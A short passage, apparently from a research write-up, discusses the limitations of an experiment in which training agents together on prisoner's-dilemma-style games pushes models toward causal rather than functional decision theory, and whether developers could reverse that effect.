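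One reader who favours FDT thought FDT would probably recommend defection in this training set-up too, so defecting there isn't by itself a sign of causal reasoning. The researchers designed the experiment to produce the effect as easily as possible, and think developers are very unlikely to train a commercial model on games that copy this dilemma so directly. When many agents train together on more ordinary tasks, they expect the pressure towards CDT to be weaker and less consistent but to act over far more training, and they don't know how large the total effect would be. Developers might also easily reverse it by training a model towards the decision theory they want.
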